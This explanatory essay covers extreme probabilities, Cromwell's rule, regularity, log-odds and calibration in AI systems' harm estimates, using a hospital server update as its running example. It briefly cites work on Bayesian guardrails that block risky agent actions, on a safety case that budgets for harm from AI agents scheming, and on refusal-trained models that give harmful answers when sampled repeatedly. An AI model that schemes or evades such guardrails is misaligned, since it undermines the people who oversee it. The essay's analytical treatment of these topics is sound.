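# Extreme probabilities and proper scoring rules in risk estimates from AI systems

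## Probabilities, odds and calibration

An extreme probability is a probability at or very near zero or one. Estimates of rare harms are nearly always extreme, and they raise two questions. The first is whether a probability may ever be exactly zero or one. The second is what makes a forecaster careful near those values, where two quite different estimates can look almost the same. Much of the work on the second question concerns scoring rules, formulas that turn a stated probability and the outcome into a penalty.

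The estimates discussed here come mainly from AI systems, which now judge how likely an answer is to be wrong or an action to do damage. People also estimate the danger of AI itself, such as the chance that it causes a catastrophe this century. An estimate of that kind concerns a single event, so there is no series of similar events to check it against. Most of the methods described below need a record of many estimates, which a system that judges thousands of proposed actions a day provides.

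As a running example, suppose an AI agent proposes an update to a hospital's servers, and someone asks an AI system how likely the update is to cause serious harm. The true probability is 1 in 10,000. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which a guardrail (a component that blocks actions whose estimated harm is above a threshold) has to rely on an estimate because nobody knows the true probability. The system in our example could answer zero, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

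The value of these answers depends on the stakes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) works through a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting wet without it is a loss of 3, so carrying it has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Similarly, in the hospital example, if blocking a harmless action is a loss of 1 unit and allowing a harmful one is a loss of L units, blocking has the lower expected loss when the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + L).

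With L at 999, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The true figure is well below that, so the update should go ahead. An answer of zero leads to the same decision, while an answer of 1 in 100 wrongly blocks the update. With L at 99,999, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. Now the update should not go ahead, and the answer of zero is the one that leads to the wrong decision. Zero would let the update through however large L became, since any loss multiplied by zero is zero. A decision-maker who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would use a different threshold. In Höltgen's example, such a person carries an umbrella whether the probability of rain is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and leaves it at home only if the probability is exactly zero.

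The number of actions matters as well as the stakes. Over a million actions like this one, the true figure implies about 100 serious harms. An answer of 1 in 100 implies 10,000, and an answer of zero implies none, which would give nobody a reason to prepare. Similarly, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day.

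Figures this small already appear in proposals for safety decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which includes the claim that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The paper splits that allowance equally between harms from mistakes and harms from scheming by an AI agent, 1 in 40,000 each. If the hospital applied a limit of 1 in 20,000 to the update, the true probability would be twice the limit, but an answer of zero would pass.

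### Credence, report and frequency

"The probability of harm" can refer to three different numbers. The credence is the probability that a person or system assigns to harm in its own reasoning. The report is the probability it states. The frequency is how often harm follows from actions of the kind being assessed. All three might be 1 in 10,000, but they can differ. A system might have a credence of 1 in 10,000 and report zero because its output format allows only two decimal places. It might also report its credence accurately when that credence doesn't match the frequency.

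A limit may apply to the credence, the reported probability or the frequency. A philosopher may hold that no credence in a possible event should be zero. A developer may forbid reports below 1 in 1,000, so a system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 must overstate the risk tenfold, though its credence does not change. A safety case of the kind just described limits the frequency of server failures, which rules about a system's reports cannot reduce.

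Credence depends on the information a person has. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of the population. Someone with no further information may put their chance of having it at 0.1%. They then take a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people with the disease as for people without it. A positive result raises their credence to about 1%, though their health has not changed.

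Whether AI systems have credences is disputed, but researchers can test whether the systems answer as if they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From the answers they inferred a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. It predicted them well for the most capable models. In those models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. In weaker models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

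In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in an answer from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, they compared this rating with the probability that the model's output layer gave to the chosen answer. Across individual cases, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135.

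The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured an internal signal that is often close to 1 in models trained to follow instructions, which leaves little variation for a stated score to track. Smolin and Wilder instead inferred belief from behaviour. The studies also used different models, and Smolin and Wilder found the close match only at the top of their range. Neither study settles much about the hospital case. Smolin and Wilder's lowest decision threshold was 5%, five hundred times the true risk of the update. When they fitted their model, they also raised any stated probability below 1 in 10,000 to that figure, so reports of zero and 1 in 10,000 counted as the same answer.

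Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had produced. This complicates the question of whose credence a probability expresses, because two runs of the same system may have different credences about the same update.

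A single update has no frequency of harm, because it will either cause harm or not. The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to it only as a member of some group of similar actions, and the choice of group changes the figure. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure was plausibly based on women with the same faulty gene, and a group matched on more of her characteristics might have given a different one. Dawid tentatively concludes that individual risk is always relative to a body of information. With enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might go to zero or one, but someone without that detail is still right to say one half, even if the world is fully deterministic. In the hospital case, "the true figure" therefore means the rate of harm among actions that look the same on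 the information available when someone must decide.

### Odds and log-odds

Small risks are close together on the probability scale from zero to one, and odds spread them out somewhat. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

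On the blog *Rationally Speaking*, Ian Pollock illustrates the difference between probabilities and odds with two jurors, one 90% sure of a defendant's guilt and the other 99% sure. The first juror's odds are 9 to 1 and the second's are 99 to 1, 11 times as high, although the two seem to agree. A third juror who claims to be 100% sure has odds of 100 to 0, which are infinite.

Log-odds, also called the logit, are the logarithm of the odds. They range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a probability of one half has log-odds of zero. The table uses the natural logarithm.

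| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | minus infinity |

Log-odds are symmetric around a probability of 0.5, so 0.9999 has log-odds of +9.21. On the probability scale, the step from 0.01 to 0.0001 is about a hundred times as long as the step from 0.0001 to zero. On the log-odds scale, the first step has a length of 4.6 and the second is infinitely long. People who disagree about extreme probabilities often have a substantive disagreement about which scale better represents how far 1 in 10,000 is from zero.

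### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability q they report, the events given that probability happen in a fraction q of cases. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Höltgen starts from a looser condition, that the reports for a set of events should add up to the number of events that occur, and derives the usual one by applying it separately to each reported value. If rain forecasts are calibrated in the usual sense, someone can work out in advance how well any rule of the form "carry an umbrella when the forecast is above a given probability" will do over the whole period.

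A number between zero and one is not necessarily a calibrated probability. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) describes an AI agent that repairs damaged images and predicts, before each step, the probability that the step will do harm. Its developers did not adjust these predictions to match observed rates, and they warn against reading a value of 0.2 as a 20% harm rate. Calibration compares stated confidence with outcomes, so a model's stated confidence can agree with an internal signal and still be poorly calibrated. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal was slightly higher in models trained to follow instructions than in base models (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be chance). But the stated confidence of the instruction-trained models was further from their actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.29 against 0.19.

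Calibration is also a weak requirement. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 50% every day, while the other alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Any forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is likewise calibrated but doesn't separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

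When the event is rare, two calibrated forecasters can lead to very different losses, as the hospital case shows. Suppose 100 of a million proposed actions would cause serious harm. Forecaster A reports 1 in 10,000 for every action and is calibrated. Forecaster B notices that 9,000 of the actions alter a live patient database and reports 1 in 100 for those, of which 90 would cause harm. For the other 991,000, B reports 1 in 99,100, and 10 of them would cause harm, so B is calibrated too. Under the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,000, no actions are blocked using A's reports, and all 100 harms occur. Using B's reports, the 9,000 database actions are blocked, which prevents 90 harms but also stops 8,910 harmless actions. With a loss of 999 for each harm and 1 for each harmless action blocked, the total loss is 99,900 under A and 18,900 under B.

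Dawid describes stricter tests that A would fail. A tester selects a subset of cases using only information that the forecaster also had, and checks whether the reported probabilities match how often harm occurred in that subset rather than across all cases. Among the database actions, A reported a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, but harm followed in 1 in 100.

Suppose a third forecaster copies B but rounds the smaller figure down to zero. A report of zero is calibrated only if the event never happens, and here it happens ten times, so the forecaster is not calibrated. This is easy to overlook because the gap between the report and the frequency over the 991,000 actions is about 0.00001, which barely affects a summary that averages such gaps.

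Höltgen cites an old finding from weather forecasting that even inexperienced forecasters can achieve calibration, except for extreme predictions. Part of the difficulty is that errors in extreme predictions can take many cases to detect. If a system reports 1 in 100 for actions whose true risk is 1 in 10,000, a test of 500 actions will probably expose the error, because the reported risk implies about five harms and most likely none will occur. If the system reports zero, the same test has a 95% chance of producing no harms and so missing the error. Even a test of 10,000 actions would produce no harms 37% of the time, and a tester would need about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

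Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. A tester who sampled only one answer would have recorded no harm for most of that 74%, and a longer test can still miss rarer failures. Any number of harmless answers is consistent with some small positive probability of harm, so a forecaster who reports exactly zero needs grounds other than the test record.

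## Whether a belief should ever have probability zero or one

The statistician Dennis Lindley held that nobody should give an event a probability of zero unless logic rules it out, or a probability of one unless logic guarantees it. He named this Cromwell's rule. *Cromwell's Law*, an archived University of Cambridge guide from Understanding Uncertainty, credits the rule to one of his books. The encyclopedia article *Cromwell's rule* traces the name to a letter of 3 August 1650, in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

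In the hospital case, the rule forbids a credence of zero no matter how many earlier updates were harmless. The rule applies only to credences, so rounding a small credence down to zero in a report doesn't break it.

### Why a credence of zero never changes

Lindley's argument relies on Bayes' theorem, which gives the credence someone should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

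P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, or the credence in H before the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. If the prior is zero, the top of the fraction is zero for any evidence, so P(H | E) is also zero, provided that P(E) is above zero. Such evidence also leaves a prior of one unchanged, because the opposite hypothesis then has a prior of zero.

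The same calculation is simpler in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as it is if H is false. Suppose one engineer has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that the hospital update contains a fault that corrupts patient records, and another has a credence of zero. They then find a damaged record, which is 1,000 times as likely if the fault exists. The first engineer's odds rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, a probability of about 9%. A second damaged record, equally strong as evidence and independent of the first, raises that probability to about 99%. The other engineer's credence stays at zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio of 1,000 are still zero.

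Lindley's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes him as recommending that people give the claim a small probability, such as 1 in a million, because if they gave it zero, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change their minds. If each sample doubled the odds, 20 samples would raise a probability of 1 in a million to slightly more than one half.

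A probability also cannot reach zero gradually. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that zero and one have infinite log-odds, so someone who starts between them would need infinitely strong evidence to reach either. Only an observation that is incompatible with a claim can take its probability to zero, and seeing an update cause no harm doesn't rule out a fault that rarely appears.

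Lindley's argument sets no lower limit on nonzero credences. Someone who gave the green-cheese claim a probability of 1 in 10^100 would comply with Cromwell's rule, but their odds would have to double about 332 times to become even. With only a few dozen samples, they would be about as hard to persuade as someone who started at zero. The rule therefore excludes credences that can never change, but it permits a great deal of overconfidence.

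### What counts as possible

Regularity is the more general requirement that every possible claim have a credence above zero. "Possible" has several meanings, and the philosopher Alan Hájek's *Staying Regular?* gives counterexamples to regularity under two natural ones. The claim that Clinton is the number 17 is logically possible, in that it contains no formal contradiction, but anyone can tell without looking that it is false. David Lewis instead counted a claim as possible if it is true in some possible world. Some possible worlds contain no thinking beings, and it would be odd to require a thinker to give any credence to being in one.

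Hájek therefore concentrates on what he calls live possibilities, which are roughly the claims that a person does not rule out with certainty. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) defines regularity in much the same way and examines four arguments for it. One is that a credence of zero can never change. Another, due to Lewis, is that a person should be able to learn any claim that is possible for them, but the usual formula for P(H | E) divides by P(E), so it is undefined when P(E) is zero.

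The third argument, which Easwaran takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is about betting. Others had published versions of it as early as 1955. If a person's credence in an event is zero, their expected cost of insuring someone against it is also zero, so they should be willing to do it for nothing. In the hospital case, the second engineer would regard it as fair to promise compensation for any corrupted records and charge no premium. But the deal does not seem fair, because the engineer could lose money on it and could not gain any.

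The fourth is that zero ought to mean something definite. A person who assigns probability zero both to a contradiction and to a fault they consider possible appears equally confident that each is false, when they are not. Easwaran suspects that this is the main reason people find regularity attractive.

### Evidence that may itself be wrong

Conditioning, the ordinary way of learning from evidence, creates a difficulty for regularity. After learning E, one replaces the credence P(H) with P(H | E). Since P(E | E) is one, E itself always receives a credence of one. If the engineers condition on "this record is damaged", they become certain of it, and conditioning on later evidence cannot change their minds, even if the record was intact and the screen was faulty.

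The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative for uncertain evidence. An observation may raise the credence in E to some value r below one, after which

new P(H) = P(H | E) × r + P(H | not E) × (1 − r)

Suppose the first engineer is only 80% sure that the record is damaged, so r = 0.8. The credence in a fault is about 9.1% if the record is damaged and close to zero if it is not, so the new credence is about 7.3%. If a colleague then shows that the screen was faulty, r can fall again, and the credence in a fault will fall with it. The engineer has to estimate r by judging how reliable the screen is, because it can't be derived from the formula.

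Under Jeffrey's rule, the second engineer's credence stays at zero. With a prior of zero, both P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are zero, and so is any average of them. Easwaran also notes that the rule, like ordinary conditioning, uses P(H | E), so it doesn't help when the evidence had a credence of zero.

In his view, ordinary conditioning need not conflict with regularity. If learning E really makes someone certain of it, "not E" is no longer a possibility for them, and regularity allows it a credence of zero. This defence works for evidence that is beyond doubt, but it is much less convincing for a line in a server log, which software can record incorrectly and an intruder can alter.

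### Too many outcomes for positive probabilities

Exact quantities are a more serious problem. Easwaran considers a dart thrown at a board so that its chance of landing in any region is proportional to the region's area. The vertical line through the middle of the board lies inside strips of ever smaller area, so the chance that the dart's centre lands exactly on the line is less than 1 in 10, less than 1 in 1,000, and less than any other positive ordinary number. If the chance is an ordinary number, it must therefore be zero. Yet the dart could land there, as it could on any other vertical line on the board.

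Easwaran also gives the example of a physical constant whose exact value is unknown, in case someone objects that real darts don't have infinitely precise centres. Scientists can divide the range of values they haven't ruled out into as many roughly equally likely intervals as they like, so the probability of any exact value is below every positive number.

Rates of harm have the same feature. Suppose a system knows only that a new type of update does harm at some rate between zero and one, and it treats all rates as equally likely. It then has zero credence in each exact rate, including 1 in 10,000 and a rate of zero, which would make this type of update perfectly safe.

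Nearly all the points on a line must have a probability of zero, however the probability is distributed among them. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of at least 1 in 10, at most a thousand can each have at least 1 in 1,000, and so on. All the outcomes with positive probability therefore fit in a single list, possibly an endless one, but the points on a line don't fit in any such list.

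In 1980, Lewis and Skyrms each suggested drawing probabilities from a larger set of numbers, the hyperreals, which the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed in the 1960s. The hyperreals include all the real numbers as well as infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. If the dart's chance of hitting the line is infinitesimal, it is smaller than 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and every other such fraction, but still greater than zero, as regularity requires.

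Easwaran sets out the philosopher Timothy Williamson's objection, which involves two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever. Coin A is first tossed at second 1 and coin B at second 2. Let x be the probability that coin A lands heads every time.

1. Coin B goes through the same kind of endless sequence, only starting a second later, so the probability that it always lands heads is also x.
2. From second 2 onwards the two coins are tossed in step, so the probability that coin A lands heads on every toss after its first is the same as the probability for coin B, which is x.
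3. Coin A always lands heads only if its first toss is heads, which has a probability of one half, and all its later tosses are heads as well. Therefore x is half of x.

The only number equal to half of itself is zero. An infinitesimal doesn't work, because half of an infinitesimal is a different, smaller infinitesimal.

A defender of infinitesimals has to reject step 1 or step 2. Ruth Weintraub rejects step 1 and holds that coin B's endless run of heads is more probable than coin A's. Easwaran is sceptical of the intuitions on both sides, because people may sense only that neither run is more probable than the other, which is weaker than judging them exactly equal. He objects that the hyperreals force a ranking here, since for any two of them, either they are equal or one is larger.

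*Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) gives a proof that if the set of possibilities is large enough, some must have probability zero, even when the values include hyperreals. This objection to regularity, the view that every possibility should have a probability above zero, doesn't depend on how anyone judges these coins. Hájek, who attributes the result to Alexander Pruss, describes the debate as an arms race in which defenders of regularity add more numbers and opponents reply with a larger set of possibilities. Defenders could choose a suitable set of numbers for each problem, but Hájek objects that standard probability theory fixes the permitted values in advance, and that without fixed values it is unclear how to state even the rule for adding probabilities.

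Easwaran's own argument is that nothing in a brain could determine which infinitesimal a person's credence is. He assumes that credences depend on physical facts, and that real numbers can describe those facts completely. But without the axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory don't prove that there is any function from real numbers to infinitesimals. He acknowledges that both assumptions are open to dispute, and his argument covers only Robinson's hyperreals, not other kinds of infinitesimal.

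### Possible claims with a credence of zero

If infinitesimals fail, some live possibilities must have a credence of zero, and the four arguments for regularity need answers. Easwaran answers that a person's state of belief includes more than a list of probabilities, because it also includes the set of possibilities they have not ruled out and their conditional credences. On some accounts, conditional credences are basic rather than calculated by dividing one probability by another. For example, the probability that the dart landed on the line, given that it landed there, is one, even though the probability that it would land there was zero.

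The argument from Bayes' theorem that a credence of zero is permanent has a gap, because it assumes that P(E) is above zero. If the evidence had a credence of zero, a claim can rise from zero to a high credence. Easwaran argues that if people can learn such evidence, a credence of zero is not permanent, and if they cannot, it is not stubborn to keep a credence at zero. Infinitesimals offer no advantage here, because an infinitesimal credence can become an ordinary one only through evidence whose own credence was infinitesimal.

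The reply does not help the second engineer much. A damaged record is an ordinary finding with a small positive probability, so the proviso holds and a credence of zero in the fault is permanent. Easwaran's examples of claims that could be true despite having a credence of zero all involve infinite precision or infinitely many events, and a fault in a server update involves neither.

He answers the betting argument by denying that expected value settles every choice. When two options have the same expected value, a person can still prefer the one with a possible gain and no possible loss. In a similar example from Hájek, option 1 pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on the midpoint of a line and nothing otherwise, while option 2 always pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but option 1 is better, and Hájek regards this as a counterexample to the usual theory of expected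 utility. A system that decides by multiplying probabilities by losses would likewise treat a possible harm with a credence of zero exactly as it treats an impossible one, unless it also recorded which harms were possible.

Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that endless coin tosses and infinitely precise spinners do not arise in scientific practice. Some related cases do, and he argues that scientists can handle them with ordinary probabilities by choosing a distribution that is regular enough for the purpose.

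A system that spreads its credence evenly over all possible rates of harm gives zero credence to "this type of update is perfectly safe", and no run of harmless updates will raise it. A second system puts half its credence on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly. After 30,000 harmless updates, the second system's credence that the rate is zero is 30,001 in 30,002, which is still below one. After the same updates, the first system puts the chance that the next one causes harm at 1 in 30,002, while the second puts it at about 1 in 900 million.

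If the next update causes harm, the second system's credence in a rate of zero falls to exactly zero, which is correct because a rate of zero is incompatible with the harm. Both systems then put the chance of harm at about 1 in 15,000. The second system can recover from its mistake because it was never certain that the rate was zero. But neither system's earlier estimate of the chance of harm from that update was zero, so Cromwell's rule could not have shown which estimate was better.

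### Logical truths and fallible reasoners

Lindley allowed logical and mathematical claims to have a probability of zero or one, and the standard theory requires it. The probability of a claim that is true in every possible case is the total probability of all the cases, which is one.

The standard theory requires a credence of zero in any mathematical falsehood, even before checking, which is very demanding for a reasoner with limited time. Someone who has not done the arithmetic might reasonably put the chance that 2,047 is prime at one in four, but the theory requires zero because 2,047 is 23 times 89. Even someone who has checked may have made a slip or overlooked a flaw in an argument.

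Lawrence Crocker, in *For Bayes*, argues that Lindley was wrong to exempt logical truths from Cromwell's rule. He says that beings who do not know everything cannot be certain even of simple logic and mathematics in the demanding sense that a probability of one implies. According to Arbital, some people also extend the rule to logical facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues from log-odds that zero and one are not probabilities.

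Lindley's exception can be dropped without violating the rules of probability. On Easwaran's account, the possibilities that a person has not ruled out can include contradictory ones. For example, someone who has not factorised 2,047 can give a positive credence to the possibility that it is prime. The possibilities that remain open still have a total probability of one, as the theory requires. Without the exception, the rule forbids certainty about any particular theorem, so a reasoner who follows it no longer has the credences of a perfect logician.

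*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how a reasoner in this position can assign credences. A program assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them while a separate process works through the proofs in a formal theory. Over time, the probability of every provable sentence approaches one and that of every disprovable sentence approaches zero. The paper's non-dogmatism result is that the probability of any sentence the theory can neither prove nor disprove converges to a value strictly between zero and one.

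This result fits Lindley's exception fairly well, since only proof or disproof leads to a probability of one or zero, and a provable sentence can have a middling probability until its proof is found. But the result assumes that the process searching for proofs never lists a false one, so it doesn't address Crocker's worry about reasoners who cannot be sure of that.

### The ideal posterior and the trained predictor

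*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe AI system and treats the ideal credence differently from the trained system's output. The system is a neural network that would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about whether an action will cause harm. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the credences that result from conditioning a prior on a fixed set of data. The paper is theoretical and gives requirements for the system without building it.

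The prior has to give a positive probability to every causal model, which is a program that describes how some facts cause others. This applies Cromwell's rule to explanations of the world. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be put in a list, and each can have an ordinary positive probability while the total stays at one.

The posterior may still be exactly zero or one for some statements. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include the outputs of computer code, proven theorems and contradictions. They call a variable deducible from an event if the event has a positive prior probability and the variable's probability given the event is zero or one.

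The trained predictor, by contrast, always gives a probability strictly between zero and one. It works with log-odds, and a probability of exactly one would require an infinite value, which would disrupt the calculations that adjust the network during training. The paper describes the restriction as "a training convention only" and allows the predictor to approach zero or one as a limit, so the restriction doesn't imply that theorems are doubtful. The predictor also stores its probabilities with a fixed number of binary digits. With 16 digits, the smallest positive probability would be 1 in 65,536, which is too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million.

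An answer of 0.97 for a proven theorem would therefore reflect the predictor's limits. Deducing what follows from the data can take a lot of computation, and the paper does not assume that the predictor recognises every deducible statement. The paper's main concern is confident answers to questions on which the ideal posterior is uncertain. It argues that these errors become vanishingly rare with enough computation, but real systems have only a finite amount, so the result does not give their error rate.

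The posterior comes from ordinary conditioning, so everything in the data has probability one. The proposal limits the danger by being careful about what counts as data. Jeffrey's rule would lower the engineer's credence that the record is damaged, whereas the proposed system would usually store the weaker statement that a named source reported damage at a certain time. It can be certain of that statement and still doubt the damage. However, the system stores measurements, executed computations and proofs as plain facts, and Bengio and colleagues accept that errors may occasionally enter this way. They recommend checking the data and answering more cautiously where its quality is in doubt.

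None of the exceptions to Cromwell's rule covers the hospital update. A fault in the update is an empirical possibility that ordinary evidence could reveal, so assigning it zero probability would be a mistake even if the update later proved harmless. A system can assign zero probability to a contradiction, to an exact rate of harm on a continuous scale, or to a hypothesis that an established fact contradicts, and still assign a small positive probability to the next update damaging a patient's records.

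## What log-odds show about extreme probabilities

Log-odds turn Bayes' theorem into addition. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

new log-odds = old log-odds + logarithm of the likelihood ratio

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the last term the weight of evidence. A given piece of evidence shifts everyone's credence by the same distance along this scale, whatever they believed before. The distance between two credences is therefore the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other.

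### Evidence in decibels

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995) expresses odds in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, 10 to 1 is +10, 100 to 1 is +20, and doubling the odds adds about 3. Jaynes once tried to rewrite his text in natural logarithms, which make neater formulas, but found that nobody could interpret a conclusion without first translating it back.

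Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, gives an example that starts with a probability of 0.0001, or about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels, which gives −20 decibels, or a probability of about 0.01. In the hospital case, each damaged record added 30 decibels, which took the first engineer from −40 to −10 and then to +20.

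Alan Turing used the same scale to break ciphers in the Second World War. His *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset in 2015) calls the unit a deciban. His worked example uses invented statistics about a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies that way, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in his bed (+4.3), his father died of heart failure (+3.8) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (+10). The total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, thought that the smallest weight of evidence a person could notice was about one deciban, which raises a probability of 50% to about 56%.

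The sum is correct only if the three facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. Two server logs that copy readings from the same faulty sensor, for example, are not independent and should count as one piece of evidence.

The weight of evidence also depends on which alternatives are being considered. Jaynes imagines eleven widget machines, ten that make one widget in six defective and one that makes one in three defective. A tester picks a box of widgets at random, so the claim that it came from the bad machine starts at −10 decibels. Each defective widget adds 3 decibels to that claim, and each good one subtracts about 1. If the first eleven widgets tested are all defective, the claim reaches +23 decibels, or 99.5%.

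But eleven defective widgets in a row would make most people suspect something worse than a machine with a one-in-three defect rate. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, that a machine has broken down and 99% of its widgets are defective, with a prior of one in a million, or −60 decibels. The eleven widgets are enough to make a breakdown more likely than not. The first few each add 7.7 decibels to the breakdown hypothesis, while the main alternative is still an ordinary good batch. The later ones each add 4.7, because the main alternative is then the bad machine.

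A tester who leaves out the breakdown in effect gives it a probability of zero, and ends up almost certain of the wrong answer. A prior of one in a million is enough to prevent this. Turing gives a similar warning. He calculates that three messages with the same two letters in the same places would raise the odds of a suspected rule from 1 in 5 million to about 60 to 1. He then calls this argument somewhat fallacious, because it compares the rule only with pure chance when there are endless other theories.

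### The argument that zero and one are not probabilities

Cromwell's rule treats zero and one as probabilities that people should rarely assign. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that they are not probabilities at all. His argument has four steps:

1. Log-odds are as legitimate a way of expressing uncertainty as probabilities are, and on the log-odds scale learning from evidence is addition.
2. On that scale, a probability of zero lies at minus infinity and a probability of one at plus infinity.
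3. Every piece of evidence has a finite weight, so no finite amount of evidence moves a belief from an ordinary point on the scale to either end.
4. Zero and one are therefore not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer, although one can keep counting upwards without limit.

The second step is correct, but which probabilities become infinite depends on the choice of scale. On the plain odds scale, a probability of zero has odds of 0, and only a probability of one has infinite odds. The logarithm of the probability is 0 for a probability of one and infinite only for a probability of zero. Yudkowsky can answer that log-odds are special because evidence adds on that scale, but then the argument depends heavily on the third step.

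That step fails when people observe something that a hypothesis rules out. For example, if the hypothesis is that updates of a certain type never damage a record, and one does, the likelihood ratio against the hypothesis is infinite.

The usual reply is that observations are uncertain too. The engineers see the damage only as a reading on a screen. If the screen wrongly shows damage once in a million readings, that reading has a probability of one in a million under the hypothesis, so it counts against the hypothesis by at most 60 decibels. A second reading from the same screen may add very little, because one fault could produce both. Jaynes likewise says there is always a small chance that the data are wrong. For most problems, though, he prefers a reasoner that accepts what people tell it, since one that became sceptical by itself would be harder to control.

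This reply keeps claims about the records from becoming certain, but someone who conditions on "the screen showed damage" still becomes certain that it did, unless they use Jeffrey's rule for that statement too.

Another objection is that the rules of probability require a probability of one for claims such as "it will rain or it will not". Yudkowsky anticipated this and replied that a real die can land on its edge, so even the six faces do not quite cover every possibility. Adding a symbol for everything that nobody has considered would make the total infinitely certain again. He would prefer a theory without such symbols, though he does not supply one, and he accepts that theorists would have to rederive some standard results.

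He later described the argument more modestly, saying he mainly wanted to ask whether probability theory could do without a special case, other things being equal, since calculations with infinities often go wrong. He added that people often do badly when they claim infinite certainty. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to reasoning in log-odds, allows probabilities of zero and one because an ideal reasoner's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to one. But it suggests that ordinary people consider avoiding extreme probabilities even in that case.

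The modest version is much easier to defend. It is advice about which credences to hold, and someone can follow it while using the standard theory, in which a contradiction has a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and his critics could agree that the credence in harm from the hospital update should be above zero, and they would differ only about whether zero counts as a probability.

### Equal steps with unequal harm

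Log-odds measure evidence well but expected harm poorly. The table lists four risk reductions of almost equal size in decibels and the number of harms each would prevent over a million actions.

| Reduction in risk | Change in log-odds | Harms prevented per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 to 1 in 11 | −10.0 decibels | 409,091 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | −10.0 decibels | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | −10.0 decibels | 90 |
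| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | −10.0 decibels | 9 |

If the harms are equally bad, cutting a risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents 1,000 times as much expected harm as cutting one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. If the two reductions cost the same and a hospital can afford only one, it should choose the first, even though they look about the same size on a log-odds chart.

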